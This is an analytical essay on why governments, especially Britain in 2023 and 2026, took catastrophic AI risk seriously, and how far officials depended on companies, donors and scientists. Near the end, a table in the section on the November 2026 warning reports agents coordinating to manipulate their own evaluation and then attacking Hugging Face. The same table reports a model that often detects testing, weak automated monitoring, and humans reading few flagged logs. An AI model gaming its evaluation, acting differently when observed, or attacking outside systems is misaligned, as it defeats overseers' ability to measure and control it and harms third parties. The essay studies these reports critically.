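Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, interviewed 16 people between late 2019 and 2020, well before ChatGPT. The interviewees included civil servants from the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission, and people from companies and civil society. All worked on the governance of AI or biotechnology.

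At that time, talking about global catastrophe could be a handicap. One interviewee said that it "scares" senior leaders and suggested "tail end risk mitigation" as a more familiar phrase. Another hoped that in three to five years people could raise the subject with a general without looking like a "doomsday prepper". The same person compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs, who have no time to think beyond the next thing. One would expect officials in these conditions to take cues from others, and Nathan and Hyams report a case that looks like this. An interviewee who worked to influence legislators had persuaded a senior congressional staffer that some catastrophic risks deserved more attention. The two then changed a few words in a directive to send a significant sum to research on the ethics of the subject. The interviewee said that the member of Congress "doesn't really actually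 care or understand these issues".

The story shows how an outsider can change policy without changing the mind of anyone elected. But it comes from the person who did the persuading, and people tend to remember their successes. The researchers found their 16 interviewees through contacts and referrals, and don't claim that they represent policymakers in general. The interviews are most useful as a baseline, showing that by 2020 advisers were already raising AI catastrophe with officials and that at least some senior leaders found it off-putting. If advisers did change governments' minds in 2023, something must have made officials readier to listen, and the release of ChatGPT is the obvious candidate.

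In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, mostly in the United States. They did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. They showed each interviewee a list of ways industry might influence policy and asked which mattered most.

| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it as important (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
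| Advocacy, including lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence through academia | 10 |
| Controlling information | 9 |
| Status of technical experts and executives | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

In most of the examples behind these numbers, companies opposed regulation or played down the risks rather than putting catastrophe on the agenda. Interviewees described companies telling policymakers that regulation would make the United States lose an "AI arms race" with China, or that safety and innovation were at odds. One interviewee said that executives who opposed regulation liked to promote engineers who "really understand how AI works" and were therefore not worried. Most interviewees feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of those doubted that it was happening. Most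 did not think that industry had captured American AI policy.

The study is good evidence of which channels informed observers thought important, but it can't show what any official would have believed without the companies. A study of influence also can't show whether a government that adopted a company's view of catastrophic risk was "captured". Wei and colleagues use that word only for cases in which industry influence leads to a policy against the public interest, so the answer depends partly on whether the company's view was correct.

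Public records give some idea of who gets access to officials. Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, and that industry hired 85% of the AI lobbyists in Washington. That year, 77% of senior European Commission officials' registered meetings on AI were with industry. Companies therefore had many opportunities to persuade officials, but these figures don't show what they argued for.

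### Counting influence in news reports and public comments

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) tried to use press coverage to measure the influence of AI companies in the United States, Britain and the EU. The researchers, from Trinity College Dublin, Edinburgh and other institutions, listed 27 mechanisms of capture and counted 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. They chose 25 of the articles at random from those that colleagues had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters reports published around the summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act.

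The results depended heavily on how the articles were chosen. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the forum but only 3% of the Reuters sample, and officials moving to or from industry appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively. The articles were also difficult to code. Two people read each one, and before discussing them, they had marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 of the 100 articles and no mechanisms in common in 35. They then agreed on final labels, which made the labels more careful but doesn't show that another team would reach the same ones.

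The team recorded 11 recurring justifications for industry's position, and none was that AI might cause a catastrophe. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16% of articles, and that it is red tape, in 15%. However, the team was looking for arguments that excuse companies from oversight, and might have filed an alarming claim about AI under "hyping technologies" instead. In the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, a researcher says that the team cannot draw a causal link between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of influence. News reports also cannot show whether a minister who repeated a company's argument got it from the company.

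Public comments on proposed rules give a more direct view of the information that reaches officials. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 proposed US rules and requests for information about AI, and extracted the sources each comment cited. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence overall than other commenters, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. The paper found little support for the idea that companies control what regulators know through public comments alone.

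This result is useful but narrow. A company that can speak directly to a minister has less need to cite many sources in its public comments. Counting citations also doesn't show which sources a regulator read or believed.

### Donor-funded fellows in Washington

The best-known case of outside influence on AI policy in the United States involves Open Philanthropy, a charity that mainly spends the money of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reported that it was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had in effect created in 2022, with nearly $3 million set aside for the first fellows. Three senators who led the Senate's work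 on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing bill, had an aide who had come directly from OpenAI.

Open Philanthropy also supported the think tanks that Congress turned to for advice. It gave Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology $55 million before its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. In 2023 it gave more than $15 million for work on AI and biosecurity to RAND, where Wei was a fellow and which supported the interview study described above. Open Philanthropy also had links to the companies. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, one of its senior staff sat on Anthropic's board, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic.

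Critics told Politico that this was a conflict of interest and that the network was steering Congress away from the harms of existing AI. Open Philanthropy replied that it had played no active role in choosing, training or placing the fellows, and that many of the groups it funded did not share its concern about catastrophe. Its spokesman, Mike Levine, said it was "misguided" to think that money motivated its funders or grantees, and argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic more than smaller firms. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that it did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct them to particular offices. However, Open Philanthropy had written in an August 2022 document that the programme would consider people who shared its interest in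 global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued "ideological diversity".

The reporting shows who paid the fellows and where they worked, but the evidence of what they did there is weaker. Politico relied partly on a web page describing the fellows' expected duties and on photographs of two fellows at a Senate forum. Some offices played down the fellows' role. An aide to the Senate Commerce Committee, for example, said that its fellow had worked largely on a law about computer chips. The pattern also fits Hall and Deardorff's account, since several fellows went to senators who were already leading on AI. Senator Mitt Romney praised testimony by a RAND researcher and others for having "underscored the fright that exists in my soul", which suggests that he was already frightened before he heard it.

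To show that the fellows changed minds, a researcher would need a design similar to Fong's. The researcher could compare how senators' positions changed after a fellow arrived with how positions changed among senators who wanted a fellow but did not get one. Nobody appears to have done this, and it would be hard to do well because an office that asks for an AI fellow is probably already interested in AI.

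Companies as well as donors were filling gaps in Congress's expertise. Wei and colleagues cite a later Politico report that Google and Microsoft were also funding congressional AI staffers. Zwetsloot said that Congress needed its own experts partly so that corporate lobbyists would not overpower it. By that reasoning, a donor-funded fellow may make an office less dependent on companies, although the office still depends on outside money.

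In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist advising President Trump on AI, made a much broader accusation. Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of wealthy donors. The donors belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Sacks drew on work by the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of groups concerned with existential risk from AI and traced more than $1 billion to a small circle of donors. He also cited a poll in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

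Open Philanthropy replied that AI had enormous potential as well as unprecedented risks, and that leaders across the political spectrum shared this view. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes in support of effective altruism, answered that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which the donors don't talk about. Adelstein added that a risk isn't refuted because some wealthy people agree that it exists.

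Weiss-Blatt's total also covers money spent on studying and reducing the risk, so it doesn't measure spending on publicity alone. Sacks gave no evidence that donations caused the gap between Chinese and American respondents in the poll, which could also reflect differences in the two countries' media, economies and governments. Even if donations did cause the gap, that would explain public opinion but not necessarily what officials believe. Sacks's own position also fits the theory poorly, because the donors had spent years paying for fellows and think tanks in Washington, yet by 2025 he was the president's adviser on AI and was dismissing the result as "propaganda money".

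## Why did the British government change its position in 2023?

The British case is easier to follow than the American one because the government changed its emphasis in about ten weeks and published something at most stages. On 29 March 2023, ministers mentioned existential risk from AI in one sentence of a white paper. On 7 June, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a global summit on AI safety, and the government cited experts who had compared the danger to pandemics and nuclear weapons.

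The government's own AI specialists can't have had much influence on the change, because there were very few of them. In the Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023), the transcript of a House of Lords hearing, the investor Ian Hogarth recalls that when he took charge of the government's AI taskforce that summer, he found one researcher with a background in machine learning in the technology department. The Government Office for Science was still working on its own review, which it finished in September. Unless the intelligence agencies had unpublished assessments, ministers in June were relying on judgments from outside the government.

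The government moved the risk much higher on its list of priorities and hired people to work on it. But it had called specific rules for the most capable models premature in the white paper, and in November it still had no plans for a bill.

### From the white paper to the taskforce

The UK government had already planned two actions on long-term risk in its 2021 strategy. The Office for AI would coordinate an assessment of it across departments, and officials would consult the security services and leading researchers on how to "anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks". These were the last two of ten actions on governance, listed below technical standards and algorithmic transparency.

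In its March 2023 white paper, the UK government said that a pro-innovation approach meant tolerating some risk. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) still welcomed the paper's brief mention of existential risk and looked forward to advising on the proposed monitoring of risks. The Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause appeared at about the same time, too late to affect a document that ministers had promised for early 2022. Hogarth signed the letter, and in April he published an article warning of a race towards "God-like AI".

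On 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In a joint statement, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (UK Government, 2023), they said they had discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". Because the statement was joint, it doesn't show who raised existential threats. The companies agreed to work with the new taskforce, and the statement described Britain as well placed to lead the international discussion. Two days later Sunak also met the head of Google's parent company to discuss opportunities for growth, according to the UK Government's *PM meeting with Sundar Pichai* (2023).

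The Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction on 30 May, with the same three executives among the signatories. Sunak responded that the government was looking at the issue very carefully. Eight days later, the UK Government announced the summit in *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*. In it the government mentioned the experts' warning, recent G7 talks and the meeting with the three companies. The announcement also included praise from Hassabis and Amodei, and news that Palantir, an American data company, would make Britain its European headquarters for AI.

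Hogarth's appointment followed on 18 June. *Tech entrepreneur Hogarth to head UK's AI taskforce* (2023), a Reuters report carried by the Financial Express, describes his brief as taking forward safety research before the summit. The taskforce's original purpose had been to build national capability. On 7 September ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. In its *first progress report* (2023), its staff described their mission as building a team that could evaluate risk at the frontier of AI. They wanted a "neutral third party" to develop the tests, so that companies would not be judging the safety of their own systems.

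### The advisers and their ties

In August, the government named Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black as the representatives Sunak had chosen to negotiate the summit (UK Government, *Iconic Bletchley Park to host UK AI Safety Summit in early November*). The taskforce had a seven-member advisory board (techUK, *First Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute*), with Clifford as vice-chair (techUK, *Frontier AI Taskforce*). Computer Weekly reported that another member, Paul Christiano, had previously led a team at OpenAI.

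| Person | Role in 2023 | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Chair of the taskforce | Co-founder of the concert service Songkick and investor in AI companies |
| Matt Clifford | Summit representative and vice-chair of the board | Head of Entrepreneur First, which helps people start technology companies, and chair of ARIA, a state research funder |
| Jonathan Black | Summit representative | Civil servant on leave at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government |
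| Yoshua Bengio | Board member | Pioneer of deep learning and head of the Mila institute in Quebec |
| Paul Christiano | Board member | Co-founder of the Alignment Research Center who had led OpenAI's work on aligning language models |
| Anne Keast-Butler | Board member | Director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency |
| Matt Collins | Board member | Deputy national security adviser |
| Alex van Someren | Board member | Chief scientific adviser for national security |
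| Helen Stokes-Lampard | Board member | Family doctor and chair of the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges |

Critics saw two kinds of ties, one of which was investment in AI companies. Hogarth had invested in Anthropic, the London AI firm Faculty and the AI safety company Conjecture. He told the Lords committee that he and the department's top civil servant had gone through all his investments and agreed which ones he should sell. He was unpaid, and said there was some "definite lunacy" in selling valuable shares to take the job. The committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, suggested that the department publish what it had done about the conflicts.

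The other alleged tie was to effective altruism, a movement that provided much of the funding for research on existential risk. Three of the taskforce's first four partner organisations had received money from donors linked to the movement. David Krueger, a Cambridge researcher who joined the taskforce, had a $1 million grant from Open Philanthropy, and one of his doctoral students had been advising the technology department since April. At an effective altruism conference in London in June, Clifford encouraged people who cared about AI safety to work in government, because most people in policy did not know the arguments. Mhairi Aitken, an ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, objected that the taskforce was giving most weight to industry and the overlapping effective altruism movement. Andrea Miotti, who worked at Conjecture and was himself worried about catastrophe, thought effective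 altruists had become too subservient to the AI companies.

The government denied that effective altruism had shaped its policy. A spokesperson said that Clifford was not part of the movement's core and that the taskforce was also meant to secure the benefits of AI. The board's membership partly supports the denial, since three of its seven members came from national security and only Bengio and Christiano were AI researchers. But in September Baroness Harding, a member of the Lords committee, pointed out to Hogarth that the board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. Hogarth cited Stokes-Lampard as someone with a different point of view and said that more appointments would follow. He explained that he had started with cyberattacks and biological weapons because "people inside the frontier community have started to point at" those dangers.

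Hogarth's answer is probably more informative than the list of grants. A grant shows that a donor and a researcher agreed about something, whereas Hogarth described how the taskforce had chosen its first subjects.

### What Clifford and Mian told Parliament

A week after the summit, Clifford appeared before the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee with Emran Mian, the technology department's director general for digital technologies. The committee published the transcript as *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023).

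Clifford explained the summit by pointing to AI companies' rising spending. OpenAI had finished GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, at a rumoured cost of about $60 million, and he expected models costing 10 to 100 times as much to appear in 2024. Greater investment had so far produced greater abilities, but even the developers could not predict which ones. The government therefore wanted to act during what Clifford called the "calm before the storm". This is a reasonable argument for paying attention to AI, and it does not depend on trusting an executive's feelings about extinction. It is weaker as evidence of why Sunak acted in June, because Clifford became the prime minister's representative only after Sunak had announced the summit, and he introduced his account of Sunak's reasoning with "I think".

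Katherine Fletcher, a Conservative MP, asked whether safety rules might leave only large developers able to compete. Clifford agreed that this was a huge risk, but said the government had avoided it by testing the models of a few very large corporations and leaving small firms alone. He disagreed with commentators who called this regulatory capture: "If you are building something unusually powerful you should face unusual scrutiny." But earlier in the session he had described the testing agreement as non-binding, and said that in theory the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". He therefore answered the charge that the government was protecting big companies from small ones, but not the charge that it had been too lenient with the big companies by accepting voluntary promises. Clifford's business mainly supports AI start-ups, which benefit when the burden falls on the makers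 of large models, so he had an interest of his own.

Mian addressed a different complaint, that the summit had pitted companies worried about extinction against campaigners worried about present harms. He called that division "massively oversold". Civil society groups had attended, and companies also worked on bias. Clifford added that the taskforce had shown delegates a model that gave less ambitious advice to people who seemed working class. This is evidence that the summit was broader than its critics claimed, but it doesn't help explain how catastrophic risk got onto the agenda.

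Mian also said that before the summit the department had relied on "quite a small set of organisations" for some of its technical expertise. The chair, Greg Clark, asked about the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an older source of advice that the government had abolished. Mian thought the members' terms had simply ended. Clark replied that it is normal to replace people when their appointments end.

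### Tracing the process

*Process tracing* is a method for explaining a single event. A researcher works out what steps each possible explanation implies, such as who knew what, who met whom and in what order, and then looks for evidence of those steps in documents and interviews. The method suits this case because one government changed its emphasis once, which is too little data for a regression.

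An explanation that fails a *hoop test* can be ruled out, but passing one doesn't prove much. For instance, the extinction statement could have caused the summit only if Sunak learned of the statement before deciding to hold the summit. A *smoking gun* is evidence that would be very surprising if an explanation were false, such as a memo in which an official credits a company with the idea. Most of the memos are still secret, so failing to find a smoking gun means little.

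Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that the companies gave Sunak the idea of a summit and that he got it elsewhere. A meeting with the companies two weeks before the announcement is almost certain if they gave him the idea (0.95), but also quite likely if they didn't (0.6), since a prime minister interested in AI would want to meet them anyway. Learning of the meeting therefore raises the researcher's estimate that the idea came from the companies only from 50% to 61%. Now suppose a planning document for the summit, dated April, turns up. If the researcher thinks the probability of this was 0.05 if the idea came from the companies and 0.25 if it didn't, the estimate falls from 61% to 24%.

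| Explanation | What the record should show | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Executives raising the risk or the summit before officials had plans | Government plans that predate the May meeting |
| ChatGPT | Growing concern from early 2023, whoever was advising ministers | Other governments reacting to ChatGPT in quite different ways |
| Scientists | Ministers citing researchers and acting after their warnings | A change of emphasis before the warnings |
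| A post-Brexit role | A wish to convene and lead on AI, whatever the subject | Ministers content to join another country's process |
| Earlier official interest | Staff and plans for catastrophic risk before ChatGPT | Little sign of work between 2021 and 2023 |

The most direct evidence of outside influence concerns the companies. Ritchie and colleagues write that the three executives discussed the severity of existential risk with Sunak in May and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. In its official statement, the government recorded only a discussion of "possible avenues for international collaboration". If Ritchie and colleagues are right, the companies suggested the summit two weeks before Sunak announced it. However, their account of the meeting relies on a journalist's article from 2024, and the executives may have been encouraging a plan that Downing Street already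 had.

This history is also the fullest account of the period, and its three authors work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which belongs to the network whose influence is in question. One of them, Markus Anderljung, had been an adviser in the Cabinet Office. In 2023 he was the lead author of a paper on regulating frontier AI, written with staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The three write that the notion of frontier AI "proved useful enough to gain currency", which understates the success of Anderljung's own idea. People in this position might be expected to credit events and play down lobbying, which makes their report that executives pressed for a summit a little more believable.

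ChatGPT must have contributed to the change, because many of the other possible causes had been in place for years. Haydn Belfield of CSER said in 2023 that existential risk researchers had been petitioning the government for a long time and that he wasn't sure they had got any better at it. Steady lobbying can't by itself explain a sudden change. By early 2023 ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users, and members of both houses of Parliament were asking whether the government's plans were out of date.

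But the release of ChatGPT can't explain why Britain focused on catastrophic risk in particular, because other governments responded to it differently. Ben Brooks of Stability AI told the Lords committee that the French government had responded with €40 million for open-source AI and €500 million for wider innovation. His company makes open models and he wanted Britain to follow France, but the two governments' responses did differ. The European Parliament voted in June for transparency rules on general-purpose systems.

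Geoffrey Hinton left Google in early May, before Sunak met the executives, so he could have influenced the meeting. The extinction statement came six days after the meeting, so it cannot be the reason Sunak first discussed existential threats. It may have helped persuade him to announce a summit, and the government cited it when he did. Hinton and the three chief executives all signed the statement. The government referred to "dozens of leading experts" without mentioning that they included these executives, whose meeting with Sunak it noted a few paragraphs later. Ministers may therefore have counted one group's opinion twice. The shared signatures also make it hard to separate the scientists' influence from the companies'.

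The wish for a role after Brexit is older and much better documented. In 2018, as Ritchie and colleagues recount, a House of Lords committee proposed that Britain bring countries together on the ethical use of AI, starting with a global summit in London by the end of 2019. The same committee considered hopes and fears about superintelligent machines "out of kilter with reality". So people in Westminster wanted a British AI summit five years before Bletchley, but did not then consider catastrophe a serious subject for one. In the June 2023 announcement, the government said that leaving the EU allowed it to act more quickly, and boasted that Britain ranked third in AI behind the United States and China. This ambition explains well why Britain offered to host, but not why the subject was safety, unless ministers saw that nobody else had claimed it.

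Earlier official interest is the weakest of the five explanations for the change. The 2021 strategy and the March white paper show that some officials already knew about the risk and had written it into policy, so the companies did not introduce the government to the idea. But the department had hired only one machine learning researcher by June 2023, and it would presumably have hired more if it had given catastrophic risk much attention since 2021. The early texts may have had a smaller effect by making it easier for Sunak to say that he was building on existing policy.

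The dates best fit a combination of causes: the government had wanted to lead on AI for years, ChatGPT made the technology urgent, and in May 2023 executives and scientists gave ministers a reason to lead on safety. How much the executives contributed depends largely on whether anyone in Downing Street had planned a summit before 24 May. The official papers would not normally reach the National Archives until the 2040s. Whichever explanation is right, Sunak announced the summit before his government had the staff to check what it was told, so the announcement was not an independent finding that the risk was real.

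### Sunak's later post at Anthropic

In 2025 Sunak asked the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which vetted former ministers' jobs, for advice on a paid, part-time post as a senior adviser to Anthropic. In its reply, *Business Appointment Application* (2025), the committee called Sunak the "driving force" behind the Bletchley summit and accepted that some of his policies could be seen as benefiting a company like Anthropic. But it did not think anyone could reasonably see the post as a reward for what he had done in office. The Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made specifically about Anthropic. Apart from possible encounters at large events, he had met the company once, at the May 2023 meeting with its two rivals.

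Under the committee's conditions, Sunak was not to lobby the British government for Anthropic, approach it on the company's behalf or advise on bids for government contracts until two years after he left office. He said he would have no contact with the government in the role and would give his pay to the Richmond Project, a charity he and his wife founded. According to Sunak, Anthropic first contacted him after he stepped down as leader of the opposition, more than a year after the summit.

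Sunak's job at Anthropic is weak evidence about why the government changed its position in 2023. An AI company that talks a lot about safety would be glad to hire the former prime minister who held the first safety summit, whether or not it had persuaded him to hold it. The committee's findings don't settle the question either. It considered whether the job looked like a reward, relying on what Sunak, Anthropic and the Cabinet Office told it, but a company can influence a prime minister in one meeting without promising him anything.

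## Which governments examined the risk for themselves?

When Sunak announced the Bletchley summit in June 2023, his government had almost nobody who could check what companies and scientists were telling it. By late 2026 Britain had an institute that tests AI models, sometimes before their public release, and other governments had published or commissioned studies. An endorsement based on such work adds evidence to the original warnings only if officials could have reached a different conclusion. Five conditions make that more likely.

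- *Own staff*: the state's own employees do the analysis and know enough to question technical claims.
- *Own evidence*: they run tests or collect data themselves, so they don't have to rely on companies' figures.
- *Varied sources*: they hear from people who doubt the risk and from people who gain nothing either way.
- *Freedom to disagree*: they could publish an unwelcome conclusion and keep their jobs.
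- *Timing*: they finish before politicians decide what to say.

The hardest condition for a government to meet is having its own evidence. A road safety agency can buy a car and crash-test it, but nobody can buy a model that its developer hasn't released. An assessment that meets only some of the conditions may still be correct, but it adds less to what the companies and scientists had already said.

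### The British assessment of 2023

The Government Office for Science's paper on future risks, written for the UK government, does fairly well on most of the conditions. The office's staff started work in April 2023, before Sunak announced the summit, but finished in September, three months after the announcement. They ran no tests, and some of the experts they consulted worked for the leading AI companies.

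The officials reported wide disagreement among the experts. Estimates of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would appear ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never. Several people at the companies thought some form of AGI was possible within five to ten years. Some experts expected more computing power and data to be enough to produce much more capable systems, while others thought developers would also need new technical ideas. The officials put limited trust in numerical forecasts, partly because these can draw on a narrow pool of experts, and gave ministers five scenarios for 2030.

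The officials also recognised that many of the experts who predicted that AGI would arrive soon had a commercial interest in the technology, while independent experts generally could not see how the companies' models worked inside. The people with the best access to the models therefore had the most reason to exaggerate, and the officials could not solve this problem without access of their own.

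The paper concluded that there was too little evidence to rule out an existential threat. That is hard to dispute but not very informative, because an expert who put the chance at 1 in 10,000 and one who put it at 1 in 5 could both accept it. The paper's list of abilities that future systems could have may be more useful, since later testers could look for them. One was the ability to tell a test from real use, which the AI Security Institute has since reported in an OpenAI model.

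### Studies by other governments

The United States has paid outsiders for some of its best-known analysis. The State Department commissioned *Defense in Depth* (2024) from the company Gladstone AI, whose staff interviewed more than 200 people. *Defense in Depth* warns that advanced AI could, in the worst case, threaten humanity with extinction, and states that it does not reflect the government's views.

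The Department of Homeland Security commissioned *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024) from the research organisation RAND. Congress had required a study of such risks in a law of December 2022, several months before the public warnings of 2023, which supports the assessment's independence. The report treated AI as one of six hazards, including nuclear war and pandemics, and stressed how uncertain the danger from AI was. However, Open Philanthropy also funded RAND's work on AI.

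Federal staff have also run their own tests. In September 2025 a centre in the Commerce Department compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones, and found the Chinese models less capable and easier for attackers to hijack. The tests concerned security and performance more than catastrophe, and the result suited a government competing with China.

China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national standards committee issued in 2024 and revised in 2025, lists loss of human control over AI as a risk to guard against. Chinese officials probably had less contact than British and American officials with the companies and donors behind the warnings of 2023, so their agreement could count for more than that of another European government. But the framework contains no test results, and it doesn't show whether the committee reached this view independently or took it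 from the same international literature.

The EU and Singapore relied on panels of outside experts. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) names loss of control among the risks that developers of the most powerful models should assess. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025) sets priorities for safety research, and Japan's institute published a guide in 2024 on what testers should look for. All three documents assume that the risk deserves attention and do not estimate how large it is.

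Some governments test models together. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, according to the AI Security Institute. Canada and Japan have since joined other countries in testing AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Joint testing lets each government check the other's methods, but if both then express concern about a model, they are relying on the same tests.

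### One report for many governments

The *International AI Safety Report* involves more governments than any of these. The countries at Bletchley asked for it, Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and Britain's institute provides its secretariat. About 100 researchers review the published evidence but don't run tests for the report. A panel nominated by some 30 countries, the EU, the United Nations and the OECD comments on drafts, but the writers have the final say.

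The second edition, from February 2026, said that current systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working without supervision. Experts still disagreed widely about how likely it was. That edition predates the incidents and test results that worried British officials in November.

A report like this is probably better than most governments could produce alone, especially those with few specialists. Suppose five governments study a yes-or-no question separately, and each has a 70% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 84% of the time. If the governments instead pool their experts in one report that is right 85% of the time, they do slightly better and save money. But if five separate studies all agree, a reader who started with no opinion can be about 99% confident in the answer, compared with 85% for the shared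 report, however many governments endorse it.

Bengio's other roles further reduce the number of separate judgments. He sat on the advisory board of the British taskforce in 2023, chaired one of the groups that wrote the EU code, and helped plan the Singapore Consensus. A government that consulted all of these sources would hear partly from him each time.

### The British warning of November 2026

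Britain's AI Security Institute has tested frontier models since November 2023. Its first public assessment, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, draws on two years of results. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the assessment put "evidence, not speculation" at the heart of the government's thinking.

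The institute has its own technical staff and runs its own tests, but it is part of the technology department. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also advising the prime minister at the time, Keir Starmer, when The Star published *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* in May 2026. These ties give the institute's findings a better chance of reaching ministers, but also make the institute less detached than a university or an audit office.

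The institute also depends on companies for early access to models. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that neither company would let the institute test its new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined. By late November, however, the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

The four-page letter that Burnham cited on 30 November came from the AI Security Institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. The Straits Times reported that they wrote that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they also knew of no method for ensuring that a model "consistently acts as its developers intend".

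The directors combined the institute's own measurements with figures from companies. The table sorts the main evidence by who produced it. It draws on Faisal, Woollacott's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (2026) and a German blog post, ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026).

| Evidence | Who produced it |
|---|---|
| The length of cyber tasks that AI could complete alone had been doubling every eight months. By February it was doubling in under five, and the strongest models since then have improved faster still. | The institute |
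| GPT-6.2 Astra suspected in 85% of test runs that someone was examining it. | The institute |
| When GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed another model's work, it missed known safety violations in 19% of transcripts, and in 51% when it could also read that model's written reasoning. | The institute, according to Faisal |
| Models were improving about twice as fast as before. | METR, an outside evaluator, from company data |
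| AI led 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. | Anthropic |
| The average OpenAI researcher directed nearly six eight-hour days of AI agents' work per working day, up from half a day at the start of the year. | OpenAI |
| About 30,000 agents worked at once on Anthropic's internal platform. Automated monitoring flagged about 100,000 logs, and people read about 50 of them. | Apparently Anthropic |
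| In July about 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated to manipulate their own evaluation, and about 700 of them then attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. | Hugging Face reported the break-in, while the other details probably came from OpenAI |

The directors' warning depends on two claims, that AI is speeding up AI development and that people are becoming less able to monitor it. Almost all the evidence for faster development comes from the companies, but the institute itself tested some of the evidence on monitoring. A sceptic could accept all the institute's measurements and still doubt the warning, because a decline in oversight is less urgent if AI is not improving unusually fast.

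The companies' figures are also hard to interpret. Agents did six days of work for each researcher's day, but they completed only about half of their longer research tasks without help, so the figure does not mean six times as much progress. Anthropic's 26% depends on how the company decides that AI "led" a piece of work. Both companies compete for investors and staff, and might want to look advanced. But that motive doesn't explain why a company would disclose that people read only one in 2,000 of its flagged logs, or that it learned of an attack by its own agents from the victim. A company is more believable when it reports something embarrassing, just as an adviser is more believable when giving a warning goes against the adviser's own interests.

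METR's estimate is only a partial check on the companies. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, told a parliamentary committee in a letter that the company had given METR access to internal data and documents. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" of March 2024 to October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, with substantial uncertainty. The published report has redactions to protect commercial secrets, and White accepted that these make METR's work harder for others to verify.

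The committee, which oversees business and science policy, has been gathering evidence separately from ministers. Its inquiry began on 13 October by questioning former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. Members then questioned current representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, followed by the institute and senior officials, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The committee heard from a wider range of people than Burnham did in two calls with company leaders, though nearly all its witnesses had worked for or with an AI company. After Anthropic declined to hand over METR's full report, the committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), asked to see it in confidence by 11 December.

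The institute's own tests have limits too. Its measure of cyber ability shows how well models can hack, which matters for misuse but provides little direct evidence about whether people could lose control of them. A model that suspects it is being tested may also behave differently than it would in real use, so the 85% figure for GPT-6.2 Astra is a reason to be less sure of the other results. The testers had tried to disguise the tests, according to ai-monitor.

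It isn't clear whether the institute or the companies did more to convince Burnham. On Saturday 28 November he asked Amodei and Hassabis what they were seeing in their own research, how concerned they were about the pace of progress and what governments should do. The letter is dated Sunday, and he addressed the parliamentary committee on Monday. The Prime Minister's Office said only that he had talked with both the institute and company leaders "over recent days". MPs had earlier raised a warning from the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, who put the risk of human extinction within ten years at over 10%. AJ Bell reported that Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security" in response. By 30 November he was talking about AI that could build itself without human control.

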